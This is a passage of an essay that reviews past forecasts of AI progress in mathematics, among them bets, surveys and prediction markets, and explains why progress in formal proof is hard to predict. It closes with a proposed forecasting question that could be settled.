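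That is fair for proving given statements, but his 2019 prediction also covered general reasoning, and its deadline is still three years away. A forecast made by a poor method can also come true. A line through two points would have looked just as convincing if theorem proving had taken until 2060.

Others were slower to take Szegedy seriously. In July 2026, after AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result showed that language models could eventually become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had warned about. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later.

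### The MATH benchmark and Olympiad gold

In August 2021, the research group behind the MATH benchmark set up a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on the benchmark. The forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. A result of 50.3% came out on the day the 2022 question closed, so models reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

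Other people were at least as cautious as the contest's forecasters. The researcher who ran the contest found their 2025 figure surprisingly high, and somebody had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it. He also paid a well-regarded forecasting team about $2,500 for a 2026 prediction, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then. On another contest question, about how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures, the forecasters somewhat overestimated progress.

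After an exchange with Yudkowsky in November 2021, the AI alignment researcher Christiano published the terms of their disagreement in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano confirmed after the July 2025 results that one could. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests, which didn't happen because the gold-level systems of 2025 missed the sixth problem.

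They staked reputation on the question, measured in bits. Forecasters often score such a disagreement by the ratio of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, he gains

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. One bit turns even odds between two forecasters into 2 to 1. Christiano thought even that shift might be too large, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but he too committed only to a probability well below one half.

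Some other forecasters were more accurate. Manifold's play-money market on the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 58% early on, until a trader who thought this was far too high bet it down to 40%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put the Olympiad question to a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also gives their probabilities for the scores that models went on to reach on three benchmarks:

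| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

General progress in language models raises all four scores, so the results aren't independent. If they were, and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 tries. Because they share a cause, they should be counted as closer to one big surprise than to four.

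But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

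### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Around 250 of them answered each question about a task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could prove publishable theorems within 22 years, and a 50% chance that it could solve a famous open problem within 27.

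The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gives the full wording. For the open-problem task, a system receives a list of long-standing questions, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run fits this fairly well, and came three years after the survey. Readers who suspect that the model drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work can look instead at the October results that came from a single prompt, although most of those problems were less famous.

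The question about publishable theorems is harder to settle because it requires a system to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them. AI systems now prove many theorems of that standard, but people, not AI systems, chose OpenAI's 4,000 questions. The researchers expected this milestone about five years before the famous open problem, but the open problem was solved first.

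The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the researchers named a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. One group gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, and the other within 34 years. But even halving the 27-year forecast to account for this would leave it about ten years too late.

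ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, but a comparison of the answers about publishable theorems found almost no change. Of 18 tasks from a 2016 survey, later respondents put 15 further off than the original respondents had.

### Millennium problems and the small print

The table's question about Millennium problems comes from a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explains his forecasts of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

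Mayland based his 2% on the rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. His forecast for 2027 will therefore probably score well, even though the proofs appeared in 2026. He counts seven years between publication and recognition for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem the institute has recognised as solved. A similar delay would put recognition in 2033, and the 2030 question would resolve as "no" even though AI had done the mathematics years earlier.

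Mayland's forecast was well above the panel's 20%, mainly because Hassabis had said at the beginning of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis's timing was right to within a few months, but OpenAI was the first to solve one.

In an interview transcribed in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*, Harmonic's founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, guessed that their company might win the Olympiad in 2024. The best AI result that year was DeepMind's silver. They predicted the right year for Navier–Stokes, but their date for the Riemann hypothesis was three years too late.

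In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) gave no date but came close on the form of the proof. He imagined AI producing a dense, incomprehensible, million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and added in a footnote that another AI might then digest it for people. The real proof had 17 million lines, and within days Claude had helped to shorten it.

### Daniel Litt's bet

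Deciding whether an AI has written an excellent research paper takes judgement, because there is no marking scheme as there is for an Olympiad. In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write such papers by itself by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his account of the bet. The papers have to match the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought the AI's chance was below 25%. By February 2026, he expected to lose.

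Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set up a prediction market with more detailed terms. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI may spend up to $100,000 on computing for each paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance. Litt decides who won. Traders put the chance of success at 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026.

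Later evidence favours Besiroglu. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician's comments on an AI-generated result from May, says the author would have recommended the result to the *Annals* "without any hesitation". The author also bet that progress was not about to reach a plateau, and events in the autumn supported that view. The May result would not settle the market by itself, because the unit distance conjecture is a question in geometry. OpenAI's October result on the distribution of primes is in number theory and surely important enough, but it is unclear what it cost or whether Litt would accept the written paper.

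Litt was more cautious in July 2025, just after the Olympiad results. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answering "Obviously not." The proof appeared 16 months later. His answer was defensible when he gave it, because he was describing what people could see then. He also said that some obstacles to autonomous research might soon disappear.

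Litt does not expect to lose his job, even if he loses the bet. He told Howlett early in 2026 that he didn't expect to be "useless" in five years and hoped to be doing his best work with the new tools. He argued in his conversation with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

*Forward looking*, a blog post from early 2026, made the bolder forecast that by the end of this month AI would both write and check research-level proofs in ordinary language better than the median professional mathematician. The claim about writing proofs looks right, given ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten in October, although there is no human score to compare it with. The claim about checking them is still open, because nobody has given AI systems and typical mathematicians the same long proofs to referee.

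### Mathematics first, or everything together?

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, finds it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs. He made this forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the 2025 Olympiad. It sets aside catastrophes and the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

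Hilton argued that a program can easily check an answer or a formal proof, and that researchers have needed relatively little effort to build superhuman systems in areas where automatic feedback is easy to get, such as board games. To go beyond human mathematics, AI needs problems that people haven't already solved. Given sufficient computing power, he thought it would be enough to generate varied problems automatically, at gradually increasing difficulty, and to translate informal mathematics reliably into formal mathematics. He considered both within reach.

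Running a small business gives much slower and vaguer feedback. Companies may eventually collect the long, expensive training data such work needs, but Hilton expected this to take years and thought a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible. He also estimated that AI companies had revenue equal to about 0.01% of world output in 2025. If that share grew tenfold every four years, which he calls a bullish assumption, it would reach only 1% by 2033.

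Hilton uses "vastly superhuman" to mean that anyone can submit a problem and get back a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided a human mathematician could have found an informal one in ten years. This would upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, and greatly change cryptography and software verification. Biology and most other experimental sciences would speed up much less, because a lack of proofs is not what limits them. The world economy could still be growing by less than 10% a year, though Hilton notes that jobs and politics could be severely disrupted even so.

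One reader replied that making proofs easy to produce might create new industries. A company that now builds and tests a prototype because mathematical analysis would take ten years could analyse dozens of designs a day instead. This would work only for products that somebody can describe precisely enough to formalize.

Others argue that a system this good at mathematics would soon be good at everything. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* forecasts superhuman AI mathematicians within ten years and "superhuman everything" soon after, because mathematical ability should carry over to the design of better AI. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a wager with Michael Vassar, suggests that little of fundamental importance would remain once AI beat people at mathematics. Christiano took a milder position, saying in advance that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability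 of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Replies to Hilton's essay give a more specific reason to expect broad progress. One reader guessed that the 2025 Olympiad systems had learned from better checking of informal proofs, with little help from formal ones, and Hilton agreed that formalization probably hadn't driven the results. If informal checking works that well, it should also help with software engineering and parts of AI research. Hilton replied that software that is easy to check would probably keep pace with mathematics, but most jobs involve vaguer tasks.

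The events of 2026 fit Hilton's order. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough among the year's main developments and notes that AI "still struggles to run a business". AI's trouble running a business is also a reason to think that Taelin's forecast of general intelligence in 2026, collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, was too early.

But the year's best mathematical systems were mostly general models, and scores on proofs about software rose steeply at the same time. This supports the other side's claim that mathematical skill is part of something broader. The two sides mainly disagree about how long the gap will last, and a few months of results can't settle whether it will be one year or five. Hilton's forecast may never get a fair test either, because he set aside the possibility that AI starts to build itself, and 80,000 Hours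 also lists "AI starts to build itself… maybe".

AI systems have not clearly reached his standard either. They have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run took days rather than a couple of hours, and the company published results for only a small share of its October questions. Nobody knows how many of the other questions a person could have settled in ten years.

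### Forecasts since the autumn

Tao held to his suggestion that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050 for only a few weeks. In an October interview quoted by McBurnett, he said mathematics was moving into "an industrial era" of much larger projects, but he didn't say when people might stop taking part in them.

Mathematicians have mostly responded to the November proofs by judging what AI can do now. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the point when machines visibly passed humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares it to Move 37, which startled professional players in a 2016 go match. He gives no date by which AI would do all of a mathematician's work.

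*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written in October, rejects confident predictions of that kind. It argues that they mistake proving theorems for the main purpose of mathematics, and notes that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. The first point is a good reason not to infer full automation from proofs alone. The second is a weaker reason, because people have no known way around that limit either, and AI could replace every mathematician without being able to answer every question.

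Part of the trouble is that "full automation" is vague. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao offers a template for more precise forecasts. The template is a prediction that AI tools will soon manage research-level mathematics, with blanks that the forecaster must fill in for the tools, tasks and fields, cost, amount of human supervision, success rate and quality of the results.

Full automation would require systems to work without supervision, choose the problems, and write papers that other mathematicians can use. The cost and success rate would still need numbers. Litt's bet specifies most of these terms for individual papers in one field, and it runs until March 2030.

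## Why progress in formal reasoning is hard to predict

The kernel rejects any proof with even one false step, which alone makes progress in proving hard to forecast. A model can improve at single steps for a long time while finishing almost no long proofs, then finish most of them after one more small improvement. Spending decisions, private models and badly worded questions also cause forecasting errors.

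### Small errors over a hundred steps

If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole proof succeeds with probability p^100. This is about 0.6% for p = 0.95, 37% for p = 0.99 and 90% for p = 0.999. Hardly anybody would notice a rise from 99% to 99.9% on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the success rate on whole proofs.

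*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a task can have before a model fails half the time. If the model's accuracy on each step is p, the answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The paper assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake.

The first assumption failed in their own experiment. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best model in one group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped further when they planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps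 in a single turn. A forecast based on the older kind of model's error rates would have been far too pessimistic about the newer kind.

### Checking every step

The second assumption matters more for formal proof, because Lean can check each lemma separately and the model can retry the ones that fail. This table gives the chance of finishing a proof with 100 lemmas, if all attempts are independent:

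| Chance of proving a lemma in one try | One try each | Up to three tries | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0% | about 0% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 98.8% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the second row, adding software that retries failed lemmas takes the same model from almost certain failure to almost certain success, an improvement that nobody could have predicted from trends in model quality.

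Error correction can work even without a proof checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers, the right one wins with probability

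1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the method solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. The actual run used fairly small models and made no mistakes. But the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, and the steps were given in advance.

To prove a research-level result, a system has to find the steps itself, and some lemmas may be beyond it altogether. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, of which 99 are easy and one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being proved on each try. With ten tries at each lemma, the system has about a 1% chance of completing the proof. When a system can retry, its chance of success depends largely on the hardest lemma, and for an open problem nobody knows in advance what that lemma is.

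### Budgets that change in weeks

A checker also lets a company solve more problems by using more computing power, though it takes far more. AlphaProof's success rate on past Olympiad problems rose from 33% to 58% when its computing budget per problem increased 360,000-fold. A forecast therefore needs an assumption about spending, which can change much faster than hardware does.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. The Navier–Stokes result came less than six weeks later and cost millions of dollars, so spending per announced result had risen at least several thousandfold. Jiang and colleagues report that the agents exchanged about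 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times the output of the Fermat run. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the success came from the money and how much from a better model, since the company hasn't published runs of the same model with smaller budgets.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but it was actually $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but correcting it would have closed less than half of the gap.

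### Proofs that lead to more proofs

Provers train on proofs that the kernel has accepted, so the theorems they prove can help them prove more. How far this goes depends on how many further theorems each new one leads to. Suppose training a prover on 100 newly proved theorems lets it prove 90 more, those lead to 81 more, and so on. The total levels off at 1,000. If the first 100 lead to 110 instead, and those to 121, growth continues until the supply of suitable theorems runs out. That number is hard to measure early because the two cases differ by only 20 theorems after one round.

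Published experiments look more like the first case. For example, Polu and colleagues gained about six percentage points over eight rounds. But these experiments used small models and fixed sets of statements, so they are weak evidence about a large lab that can keep adding new problems.

Models can improve quickly during training. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James Lee describes trying a model on the first batch of problems while it was still training. It solved two at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on, two of them two days apart. A test result from the start of that run would soon have been out of date. Lee doesn't say that the model was learning from its own accepted proofs, so his account is evidence that models can improve quickly, but not evidence of the feedback loop.

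Published results also lead to new results, though more slowly. OpenAI's May disproof of the unit distance conjecture had led to at least five further papers by the time of the ten summer results. The Riemann proof built on a result that OpenAI had published only 41 days before Alpöge and Claude finished. A forecaster working in September could not have known about that result.

### What the labs had not released

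At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He recalls answering that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was already three days old, and the public learned of it the next morning.

The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still about 2035 at that time. Mowshowitz cautions that many of the predictions behind that date were old, so forecasters probably expected a somewhat earlier date. He also reports that Claude gave a 0.05% chance for a 40-day window. When Claude reviewed its mistake, it concluded that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist.

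Private models have produced many of the field's surprises, including OpenAI's Olympiad result in 2025 and its Navier–Stokes proof. Outsiders can test only the models a company has released, and they often lack basic facts even about those. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record on 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the closed systems, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who wants to use training compute to predict how long a task a system can complete has only seven systems with data on both.

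### Nobody knows how hard an open problem is

The age of a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty. An old problem may have a short solution that people overlooked while trying other methods, and an obscure one may be open because few people tried to solve it. The counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem takes five pages, while the shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines of code, though both problems had been open for decades.

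Another way to measure a problem's difficulty is by how long a person needs to solve it. In an interview with Scientific American, an OpenAI researcher describes models moving from school exercises that take seconds, to contest problems that take around ten minutes, to Olympiad problems that take about 90. This trend did not hold for the research problems in First Proof's second batch, where the time each problem's author took to solve it was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models.

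Traders in betting markets have no better information. After the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the central open question of theoretical computer science, and nobody had announced progress on it. Mowshowitz calls the new price an overreaction but thinks the old one was too low.

### How well trend lines do

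Benchmarks are easier to predict than theorems. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of extrapolating scores by fitting each one to older models and comparing its predictions with newer ones. The best had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. It started from a model's release date, which worked better than training compute. They then used a similar method, with a typical error of 9.5 points, to forecast scores for January 2026. The survey that Epoch AI analyzed covered the same three benchmarks and one in mathematics:

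| Benchmark | Trend line | Median forecaster | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard problems with checkable answers) | — | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters and the trend line erred in the same direction on the first two benchmarks. On the third, the forecasters were much more accurate, partly because the trend line assumed only simple software around the model.

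Most of the famous forecasts in this field missed by years, but the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. It looked only one year ahead, and it predicted a benchmark score, which averages over many problems of different difficulty, so a somewhat better model solves somewhat more of them. A forecast of when a single theorem will be proved does not benefit from such averaging. Studies of language models in general find the same contrast. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) reports that total scores follow computing power fairly predictably, while scores on single tasks are noisy. Of the 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), only 18 improved smoothly as models grew.

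A new benchmark has no past scores to extrapolate from. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores from written descriptions of the tests and was off by about 15 points on average, though it was better at predicting which of two scores would be higher.

Old benchmarks cause the opposite problem, since a trend ends once models reach 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one common scale, but joining benchmarks can change the apparent rate of progress. Costa compared two versions of a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, using the seven systems that had scores on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the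 models.

Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares a well-known scenario of very fast progress with what happened. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation and the speedup AI gave to AI research were behind.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly or only appear to. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method usually creates the jump. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit sum rises from 50% to 90%, its average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4.5, but the share of sums it gets entirely correct rises from 3% to 59%. More than 92% of the sudden gains that others had reported on one large benchmark were measured with two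 all-or-nothing scores. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jumps became smooth curves.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests still jumped, even with smooth scores, once a model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

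Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for much of this unpredictability in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer sums than those used in training. At many sizes, the models split into one group that succeeded and another that failed, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. A lab that trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump from failure to success, even though the probability of success has risen gradually. If large models behave the same way, the best possible forecast for a single training run is a probability, and estimating it would take more runs than anyone can afford.

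For formal proof, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because an almost complete proof does not establish the theorem. Smoother measures, such as the share of lemmas proved, could still give some warning if labs published them for failed attempts, but not always, because even a continuous measure can jump. Until 2026, the best proven limit on how far the Riemann zeros could lie from their predicted line was 1/2. OpenAI reduced this to 3/8 in October, and Alpöge and Claude reduced it to 0 in November.

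### What exactly did the question ask?

A forecaster can predict the technology correctly and still get a question wrong because of how it is worded. For example, someone who expected formal systems to reach Olympiad gold first might have written a question that required a Lean proof. But OpenAI's model wrote its 2025 solutions in ordinary language, without tools, and three former Olympiad winners graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. Those solutions would not have met a Lean requirement, so the outcome would have depended on Seed-Prover. One question in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed could not be settled because it asked about a risk category that OpenAI later abolished.

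Human help also makes predictions harder. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects to the claim that AI alone solved the problem, since Alpöge guided the work for months. The objection is correct, and a question about whether "AI" would prove the hypothesis should have said whether such guidance was allowed. Marcus also believes that current AI could not have done it alone, and Claude's failure in August weakly supports this.

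### A question that could be settled

A good question fills in the blanks in Tao's template, such as the task, the cost and the human help, and says who decides the outcome. It should also count failures, which Jiang and colleagues include in their checklist for reporting results. Here is an example:

> How many of 100 unpublished research lemmas will the best publicly available AI system prove in Lean in December 2027?

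The terms would be these:

- **Ability:** proving given statements. An independent panel draws the lemmas at random from papers that mathematicians have finished but not yet shown to anyone else or to an AI system. Every lemma uses only definitions in Mathlib, and two specialists check each formal statement against the original.
- **Budget:** $100 and 24 hours per lemma, at public prices. The system must have been on sale by 1 December 2027.
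- **Human help:** none after the start, with the same instructions for every lemma.
- **Criterion:** comparator accepts the proof with only Lean's three standard axioms. Timeouts count as failures. If a system disproves a statement, the panel replaces it with another lemma and tests every system on the replacement.

The ban on other axioms is strict, but a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive warns that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Requiring systems to be on sale rules out surprises from private models, but the answer may lag behind what the labs can do. Forecasters would give a probability for each range of scores, so the result would not depend on whether a system gets 79 or 80. Computing would cost at most $10,000 per system, and the specialists who check the statements would probably cost more.
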